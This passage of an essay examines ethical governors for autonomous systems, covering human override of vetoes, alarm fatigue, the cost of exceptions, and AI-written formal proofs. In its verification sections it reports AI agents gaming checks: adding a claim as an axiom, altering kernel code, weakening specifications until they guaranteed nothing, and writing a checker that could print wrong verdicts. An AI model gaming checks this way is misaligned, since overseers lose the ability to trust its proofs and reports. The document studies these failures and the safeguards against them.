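This is easy at sea because nautical charts show most structures on the seabed, trawlers and divers are simple to locate, and few other civilians are around. If a difficult question comes up, such as whether to follow an enemy submarine into a protected marine area, the vehicle either abandons the mission or refers the question to its commanders.

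The tests cover what the vehicle does after each answer, but not whether the answer is correct. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that a robot can recognize when it is about to break an ethical constraint, and that the mission plan has already settled any conflicts between ethical priorities. The care home case could not rely on either assumption, because its main difficulties were recognizing emergencies and deciding whether privacy or safety should come first.

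Their 2022 design separates ethical vetoes from ordinary failures, so the orders can specify a different next step for each. This is sensible, but it adds cases. If all five tasks in the example had three possible outcomes, and a veto led to the same next task as a failure, the mission could unfold in 87 ways. A person could still test them all in a day or so, but a mission with twenty tasks in a row and three outcomes for each could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways.

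### Passing vetoes to people

A governor can also keep its coarse rules and let people decide when to set them aside. Arkin designed a "responsibility advisor" for this purpose, with two kinds of override, according to Communications of the ACM. One stops an attack. The other lets an operator insist on an attack that the governor has refused. For the second kind, the advisor explains the refusal, two people have to sign off, and a message goes to military lawyers for later review.

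The red button can only block attacks, so a careless operator can't use it to break the governor's guarantee. The other override can release an attack, so everyone else has to trust the people who use it too. In return, the rules can stay short, and nobody has to define every exception in advance.

Little direct evidence shows how well people would do this job. Arkin built his system as a proof of concept, and most trials of tool-call gates used a language model as the customer. But the workload could be heavy. If a governor blocked 200 actions a day and a person spent two minutes reviewing each veto, the reviews would take nearly seven hours. Retries can add to the work. With the gate in *NOMOS*, a customer's confirmation works only once, so the customer has to confirm again if a confirmed change fails and the agent retries it.

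People who see a constant stream of alerts may stop examining them, a problem that hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Suppose 1,000 vetoes reach a nurse and 200 of them are false. If she reads every one and always judges correctly, she overturns all 200. If she overrides one in ten without reading it, she releases about 80 improper disclosures. If she gets into the habit of upholding every veto, she is right four times out of five, which could easily pass for good judgment, but all 200 false vetoes stand. Requiring two signatures helps prevent careless overrides only if the second person does more than copy the first.

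Delay matters more for some exceptions than others. A lawyer who wants last year's notes can usually wait until morning, but the grandson needs an answer right away because he is already holding the cake. The situation may also change while the nurse is deciding. She might approve a conversation with a resident's daughter, and then the son might walk in before the robot speaks.

The gate in *LEANGUARD* (2026) prevents this kind of mistake by tying each confirmation to one exact action and one recorded state of the data, and by accepting it only once. The exact action matters because, in Ghosh's tests, a receiving agent could accept a person's approval of $5 as support for a $50 request until he fixed the problem. But the more narrowly each approval applies, the more often the system has to request one, which worsens alarm fatigue.

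### When a veto is the dangerous choice

All of these designs normally block an action when the evidence for it is missing. This can be dangerous, as in the smart home that did not turn on its lights during a fire. Similarly, if the robot waits for proof that it is allowed to mention a nut allergy, the resident may eat the cake.

Ciliberto and colleagues treat waiting as an action with consequences. Their travel contract has to end within 30 days, and the deadline approaches even if the system rejects every call the agent makes. Between calls, a separate control routine checks whether waiting longer could leave too little time to end the contract properly. If so, it ends the contract and refunds the money the family set aside for the agency. The parties need a proof that this routine also keeps to the contract, since it acts without the agent.

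The care home could likewise have its robot respond to a blocked warning by calling a nurse and saying, "Please check with a nurse before giving food to any resident," instead of staying silent. This discloses nothing about anyone's health, so it needs no exception, and it would probably keep the grandmother from eating the nuts. It would not help the ambulance crew, who need to know which medicines she takes. For them, the home has to either allow an exception, which may release information wrongly, or keep the veto, which may lead to a death.

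### When is an exception worth adding?

Suppose the home reviews 1,000 vetoes and finds that 200 of the blocked disclosures deserved an exception. Engineers offer a new check that recognizes 95% of these but wrongly excuses 1% of the other 800. It would remove 190 false vetoes and add 8 false permits.

Let V be the average cost of a false veto and F the average cost of a false permit. The check is worth adding if 190V is greater than 8F, which means that

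F < (190 / 8)V = 23.75V.

So the check pays only if a false permit costs less than 23.75 false vetoes. More generally, if a share p of the vetoed cases deserve an exception, and the check recognizes a share c of these and wrongly excuses a share e of the rest, it pays when

F / V < pc / ((1 − p)e).

Suppose a false veto means a daughter has to phone the home in the morning, while a false permit gives an abusive nephew his aunt's records. Most people would put up with 24 extra phone calls to prevent that, so the home should reject the check. If the disclosure is instead a warning about a nut allergy, a false veto could kill someone, while a false permit reveals only that a resident can't eat nuts. The home should then accept the check, and might accept a much less accurate one.

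The table shows how the break-even point moves when one number changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | False vetoes removed | False permits added | Break-even value of F / V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 8 | 23.75 |
| The check recognizes every deserving case | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| The check recognizes only half of them | 100 | 8 | 12.5 |
| The check wrongly excuses 5% of the rest | 190 | 40 | 4.75 |
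| The check wrongly excuses 0.1% of the rest | 190 | 0.8 | 237.5 |
| Only 50 of the 1,000 cases deserve an exception | 47.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

Engineers can improve this check most by reducing its wrongful excuses. Cutting them to a tenth makes the check worthwhile for much more sensitive information, while recognizing the last 5% of deserving cases barely changes the result. The last row shows that later exceptions are harder to justify, even with equally accurate checks, because fewer deserving cases are left by then.

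The rule leaves out the cost of building and auditing the check. If that cost is equivalent to 50 false vetoes per 1,000 cases, the net gain falls from 190 to 140 and the break-even point drops to 17.5. The rule also assumes the error rates are known. If the 1% comes from 8 mistakes in a trial of 800 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2%, which puts the break-even point between about 12 and 48. A decision that depends on whether a false permit is 20 or 30 times as bad as a false veto would need a bigger trial.

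Averages can also hide who is harmed. A resident loses her privacy so that a visitor can have a quicker answer, and she may not think that sparing other people 24 minor inconveniences justifies that loss. The error rates hold only if people keep making the same kinds of request. Once visitors learn that the robot will talk in an emergency, some will invent emergencies. Even with honest visitors, false permits accumulate as the home adds exceptions, so the home has to judge the whole set as well as each addition.

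The new check would also change what reaches the nurse. It excuses 198 of the 1,000 cases, 190 correctly and 8 wrongly, which leaves her with 802 vetoes to review, 10 of them false. She would find about one mistake in every 80 vetoes instead of one in five, so she would have even less reason to keep reading them carefully.

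## Does cheaper formal proof remove the limit on size?

In 1972 Anderson wanted a small reference monitor so that people could analyze all of it. A computer can check a proof of almost any length, but until recently people had to write the proofs, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the work this takes. AI systems now write such proofs in days. If they can verify a governor with any number of exceptions, perhaps it no longer has to be small.

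### What a proof costs

The usual benchmark is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). The research group Trustworthy Systems verified 7,500 lines of its C code with about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof. The whole project took about 25 person-years, about 12 of them spent verifying the kernel. The group finished that proof in 2009 and has kept extending it. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs now run to 1.3 million lines and must pass again before any change to the code is accepted. "Small enough to verify" therefore used to mean about ten thousand lines, and only for a team that could spend years on the work.

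Formal proof became easier to produce in mathematics first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that agents at Axiom Math have turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines. But Fermat's claim fits on one line, and a program could confirm that the agents had proved exactly that claim, whereas nobody has a one-line statement of what a governor should do.

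Proofs about software are a closer comparison. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe directing Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. It is about as long as seL4 but harder to reason about, because it runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented computers. Unlike seL4's proof, this one does not show that one program can't leak data to another, a guarantee that matters to a care home.

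Engineers also have to repeat a proof whenever the program changes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for 26 new versions of xv6, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12 hours, partly because the new version contained an extra check, which changed what the agents had to prove. A new exception in a governor would also change what has to be proved.

Agents do less well without experts to guide them. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 software projects and 90 minutes to write each program and prove it correct. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Its programs were also short, with a median of 65 lines of code and about 1,100 lines of proof. Proving most of a governor's specifications gives little assurance, because the program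 may violate one that remains unproved. The figures probably understate what is possible, because OpenAI now has stronger models and 90 minutes is a short time.

A governor's rule engine is usually much simpler than a kernel. Engineers with a clear specification can now expect to verify even an engine several times longer than those of a few years ago. Automatic solvers may be able to check the rules without a written proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that such solvers already run a billion times a day in the access controls of Amazon's storage service. For engines and simple rule languages, the effort of proof no longer limits a governor's size.

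### What a checker removes from trust, and what it leaves

People can use a proof that nobody has read because of the way a proof checker works:

1. Engineers state a claim in a formal language, for example that the governor sends health information to a barred recipient only in an emergency or under a court order.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof as a series of small steps.
3. The checker tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps.
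4. It accepts the proof if the last step is the claim.

An incompetent or dishonest prover can therefore do no worse than write a proof that fails. A longer proof only takes more computer time, and the whole xv6 development needed 81 minutes of it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could be fairly relaxed about the specifications of individual functions, because a mistake that mattered would have made the final theorem fail.

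However, the prover must not be able to change the axioms. One agent could not prove a claim about file storage because the xv6 kernel had a bug. It first altered the kernel's code, and on another attempt it added the claim as an axiom. An automatic report of the axioms exposed the addition.

The checker does not test whether the claim is the right one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software, written and verified by AI agents, in which a transposed derivation of cryptographic keys passed every proof obligation. In the xv6 project, a theorem that files survive a crash was worthless for some time because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

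A proof about a physical system also relies on a model of that system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. For instance, the model's disk carried out requests in order, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and then had to revise the proof.

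The xv6 proof hardly deals with evidence sources, because a kernel can handle bytes correctly whether or not the information in them is true. The care home's governor depends on judgments about whether its information is true, and a cheaper proof won't fix a faulty fall sensor or expose a forged consent form.

The checker also stays in the trusted part. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its core that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. Ramana Kumar had discovered the bug and used it in a fake proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, everyone who reviewed the proof spotted the cheat, but its author bets that within a year such a proof will survive both human and AI review. A second checker is a sensible precaution, and one called nanoda did not have this bug,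 but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit this bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda.

Some failures come from the way people use a checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean appeared to accept. The lines use an option that lets compiled code settle a step, so people must also trust the compiler. Anyone who checks the axioms Lean lists for a proof can see whether it used this option.

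The same goes for the software that runs a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million automated tests of a compression program that AI agents had written and verified. The tests found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which Tether's developers list among the things their users must trust, and a crash in an unverified part of the program. They found no memory errors in the verified code.

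AI agents can also write checkers, with the same caveats. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote over 87,000 lines of Rust for three verified checkers. One passed verification even though it could still print the wrong verdict. Independent review and tests that the agents could not influence found this fault and several others that the agents' own tests had missed.

### Verifying and auditing

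Anderson's phrase "small enough" covered two needs, verification and auditing, that are now becoming separate. A machine can verify a governor if the governor has a formal specification and a person or machine can find the proof. Auditing requires a person to read the governor and judge whether she wants what it does. When people did both jobs, a short program made both easier. A rule set with ten thousand exceptions written by AI agents might now be easy for a machine to verify but practically impossible for a person to audit.

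Proof doesn't always leave people with less to read. To understand exactly what the main xv6 theorem guarantees, a reader has to read 4,627 lines of definitions and the 21,212-line standard model of the processor, while the kernel itself has only 6,657 lines. About 3,000 of the 4,627 lines describe the computer and its devices, and other projects could reuse them. The remaining 1,600 or so mostly specify what may appear on the screen after each command, and somebody has to decide whether they are right.

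An audit can also reveal faults that violate no stated property. In xv6, a request to stop process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an unused slot, and the next program to occupy that slot terminated as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's safety invariants, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it because the command's specification looked odd when they wrote it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of 500 real software problems, has a similar safeguard in the settings that require a proof. A solution must also pass hidden tests, and at least two of three adversarial auditors must agree that the verified program corresponds to the actual fix.

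### The argument from short invariants

A defender of large governors can accept all this and still argue that people don't need to audit the rules. People can write a few short invariants and have a machine prove that the rules satisfy them in every possible case. The rule set can then grow freely, and AI agents can write most of it, because any exception that breaks an invariant fails the check. The smart home's fire property and Tether's invariants work this way on a small scale.

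The care home could try two invariants for disclosures of health information:

- **Bar:** the robot never tells anyone the resident has barred.
- **Emergency:** in an emergency, the robot may always answer a clinician who is treating her.

The second requirement is there because a governor that blocked everything would satisfy the first. But the two requirements contradict each other if a resident has barred her own doctor and then collapses. Machines are good at finding such conflicts. When Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, the proofs exposed errors that manual review had missed.

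The home has already decided that a bar gives way to emergencies and court orders, so it adds both to the first invariant. With the letters from the disclosure rule (B for barred, E for emergency, O for court order, T for treating clinician), the invariants become

permit ∧ B → E ∨ O

E ∧ T → permit.

The home's current rule satisfies both. Suppose people or agents now propose some bad changes to it:

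| Mistaken change | Bar invariant | Emergency invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visitors may hear anything, even if barred | Catches it | Misses it |
| Weekly visitors may hear anything unless barred | Misses it | Misses it |
| No disclosures at night without a nurse's approval | Misses it | Catches it |
| An ambulance crew may have the whole record, including old psychiatric notes | Misses it | Misses it |
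| Any fall in the past month counts as an emergency | Misses it | Misses it |

The last change is the most worrying, because it would let a barred son read his mother's records for a month after she stumbled. Both invariants use the predicate "emergency", so changing its definition changes their meaning without breaking the proof. People who rely on the invariants also have to audit the predicates' definitions.

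The second change passes for a different reason. When the robot proposes to disclose health information, the other six predicates can combine in 64 ways. The bar invariant requires a veto in 8 of these cases, and the emergency invariant requires permission in 16. Either verdict is acceptable in the other 40, so 2⁴⁰ policies (about a trillion) satisfy both invariants. Under one of them, the robot may disclose any health information to any stranger the resident has not barred.

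### Invariants need exceptions too

The home can exclude that policy with a third invariant, that the robot never discloses health information without one of the five accepted reasons:

permit → C ∨ T ∨ E ∨ O ∨ G.

This stops the stranger and the weekly visitors, but it also stops the warning about the nut allergy, which the home wants to allow. To allow it, the home must add an exception to both the rule and the invariant, and it must do the same for every new reason to disclose. People were supposed to be able to read the invariant instead of the list of exceptions, but the invariant is no shorter than the list.

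Together, the bar invariant and the third invariant require a veto in exactly the 9 cases that the home's rule blocks, so they are the same rule in another form. Invariants can be much shorter than a rule only if they leave many of its verdicts open, and people who care about those verdicts still have to read the rule.

The xv6 theorem needed an exception as well. A user can type a command that overwrites the program that reads commands, and after that nobody can guarantee what will appear on the screen. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore wrote each guarantee about the screen as "either this holds or the user has broken the conditions". Their guarantee that users cannot corrupt the kernel has no such exception.

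The defender's argument is stronger when a rule set grows in detail without adding new reasons to disclose. Suppose a hundred residents each specify who may hear about which illnesses and at what times of day. That could take thousands of lines, but all of them determine whether a resident has consented. The three invariants stay the same, and a machine can recheck them after every edit. No family's preferences could then release records to someone the resident has barred, except in an emergency or under a court order. Someone would still have to check that the lines match what the residents asked for, but each resident could check her own.

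The home would also have to prevent whoever writes the exceptions from changing the invariants. Early in the xv6 project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and the agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing. The researchers then put the two in separate files so that the agents could tell which files not to change.
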